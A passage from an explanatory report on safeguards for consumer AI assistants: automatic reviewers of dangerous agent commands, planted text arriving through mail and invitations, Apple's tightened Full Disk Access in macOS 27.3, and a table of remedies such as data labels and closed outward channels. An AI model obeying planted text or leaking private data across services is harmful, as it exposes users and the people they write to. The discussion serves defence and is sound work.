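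Anthropic also compared auto mode with 1,053 paid developers, replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the developers refused it, whereas auto mode would have blocked 89 per cent of these commands. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its reviewer outperforms people, but the gap is large and fits the evidence on consent fatigue. For this kind of harm, an automatic reviewer is probably better than constant requests, although this one would still have missed about one dangerous command in nine.

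These results apply only partly to a personal assistant with many connectors. The underlying models can be the same, and a model that ignores planted text in a code repository should often ignore it in an email. But strangers can send mail, invitations and payment descriptions directly to a consumer's assistant, while a coding agent mostly reads material a programmer has chosen to work with. Muse and dots also run on other companies' models with other safeguards, so the zero figure does not apply to them.

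Harm is also easier to recognise in code. Almost any reviewer would find a command that deletes a database suspicious, but would see the harm in a message with a home address only if they knew that the seller had not agreed to the sale. A convincing test for consumer assistants would use mail, money and chat together, include requests in which the right recipient depends on the circumstances, and measure how many legitimate tasks the reviewer refused.

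### Apple's limits on Full Disk Access

An operating system can enforce limits that an app's developer can't override. In *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access*, Gruber (2026) points out that an app like Muse can't read iMessage or WhatsApp messages on an iPhone, even if the user grants every permission it requests. On a Mac, granting every request can give the app access to almost everything on the disk. Gruber thinks many Mac users don't realise this, because they expect the computer to protect them as their phone does.

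On 2 October 2026, shortly after the dispute over Muse and Jason Aten's messages, Apple announced that it would tighten Full Disk Access. It said that the permission exists mainly for backup apps, but that some developers were using it in ways that exposed files, mail, messages and browsing history without users fully understanding this. Apple added that this could compromise the privacy of the people users write to, and that the risk would grow as AI agents became more capable. It gave no date or details at first (Pogorelec, 2026, *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful*).

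Developers objected that Apple was discouraging broad access without ever having let them request anything narrower. Tsai (2026), in *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening*, gives the example of SpamSieve, Tsai's own spam filter. It needs only the user's mail, but Full Disk Access also covers their messages and browsing history, and users could not see what an app had read. Tsai argued that a frightening warning would deter people without protecting those who went ahead, many of whom do want an assistant to search their mail.

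Apple answered part of this criticism with its first changes, which appeared in a test version of macOS 27.3 on 16 November. When someone adds an app to the Full Disk Access list, the default button now lets them choose particular folders. To grant everything, they have to confirm each type of data separately and enter their password, according to *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026). Apple also separated the permission to control other apps from the features for people with disabilities. A user can now let an automation tool control Mail but not Messages, according to *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026).

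These controls came with new inconveniences. Apps still could not tell the system which folders they needed, so users had to find the right ones from the developer's instructions. They also could not let an app read files without letting it change them. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* that some early testers complained of a menu bar reminder they could not dismiss. Existing permissions stayed in force, so an assistant that already had full access kept it.

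*Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps* (Pandey, 2026) reports that a later test version added Private Folders, which lets apps request specific sensitive folders. The request shows how many emails or messages the app could reach, according to *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access* (Levytam, 2026). A figure such as "48,000 messages" may convey the amount of access better than the word "mail", though nobody appears to have tested whether it changes what people choose. macOS 27.3 was still in testing in early December, so most Mac users did not have any of these controls.

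Viticci (2026), in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*, expects narrower choices to make some people more willing to try outside assistants. Viticci also has some sympathy with the complaint that Apple benefits from discouraging competitors, since Siri has comparable access without going through the same screens. The controls would protect users better if they covered Siri too.

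Apple's change reduces the private data an app can take from the computer, but it doesn't affect a connector that reads Gmail from the company's own servers. A user could deny Muse access to the Mail folder on a Mac and still give it the same messages through a connector.

### What people can use now, and what stops honest mistakes

The protections available to consumers are mostly those that change the assistant least. The table gives the position in December 2026.

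| Remedy | What it reduces | In consumer products | Effect on honest mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer connections per task | What one session can reach | Partly: users can disconnect services, and Muse can limit a permission by task or time | Prevents mistakes with data that is not loaded |
| Separate apps | Movement between services | Mainly research designs | Adds a check when data crosses services |
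| Data labels | Movement to the wrong people | Mainly research designs | Strong, if the labels are right |
| Closed outward channels | Data leaving over the web | Yes, including Lockdown Mode | Little effect on ordinary messages |
| Resistant models and automatic reviewers | The chance that hostile text works | Yes | Catches obvious harm more easily than a breach of privacy |
| Operating-system limits | Private data taken from the device | Yes on iPhone, in testing on Mac | Prevents mistakes with data the app can't read |

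Products largely lack the remedies with the strongest guarantees. The five commercial agents that Michael and Roesner examined mostly relied on frequent requests or an automatic reviewer instead. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several of the frameworks that developers use to build agents, and found a similar gap. The frameworks could limit which tools an agent has, but did not by default check whether each call was authorised. The makers of commercial agents may have added such checks themselves, but outsiders can't inspect their code to find out.

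Data labels would probably have stopped Mac's bank balances from reaching Slack, because his colleagues were not entitled to see them. Labels would have helped Matt Robb less, since a sensible label might let a buyer see the pickup address. Robb needed Muse to check that he had agreed to the sale before it shared the address, which is a rule about the order of events rather than about who may see the data.

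Labels also have to distinguish between details in the same record. In the earlier auditor example, a single label on the whole payment record would still let the card number through. *ToolMinimize* addresses this by removing unnecessary personal details from a tool call before the assistant sends it. Its evaluation covered 90 scenarios, 60 of them about tool calls, but used fixed variations to simulate the language models, so live assistants could behave differently. A filter like this can also delete something the recipient needed, and the user may not find out until the recipient asks for it.

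Until makers offer stronger separation, users can create a rough version by keeping bank access in one assistant and mail and work chat in another, with separate accounts and memories, and keeping manual approval on for sending. They then have to copy information between the two by hand, such as the amount of a bill that arrived by email, which is the work most people connected these services to avoid.
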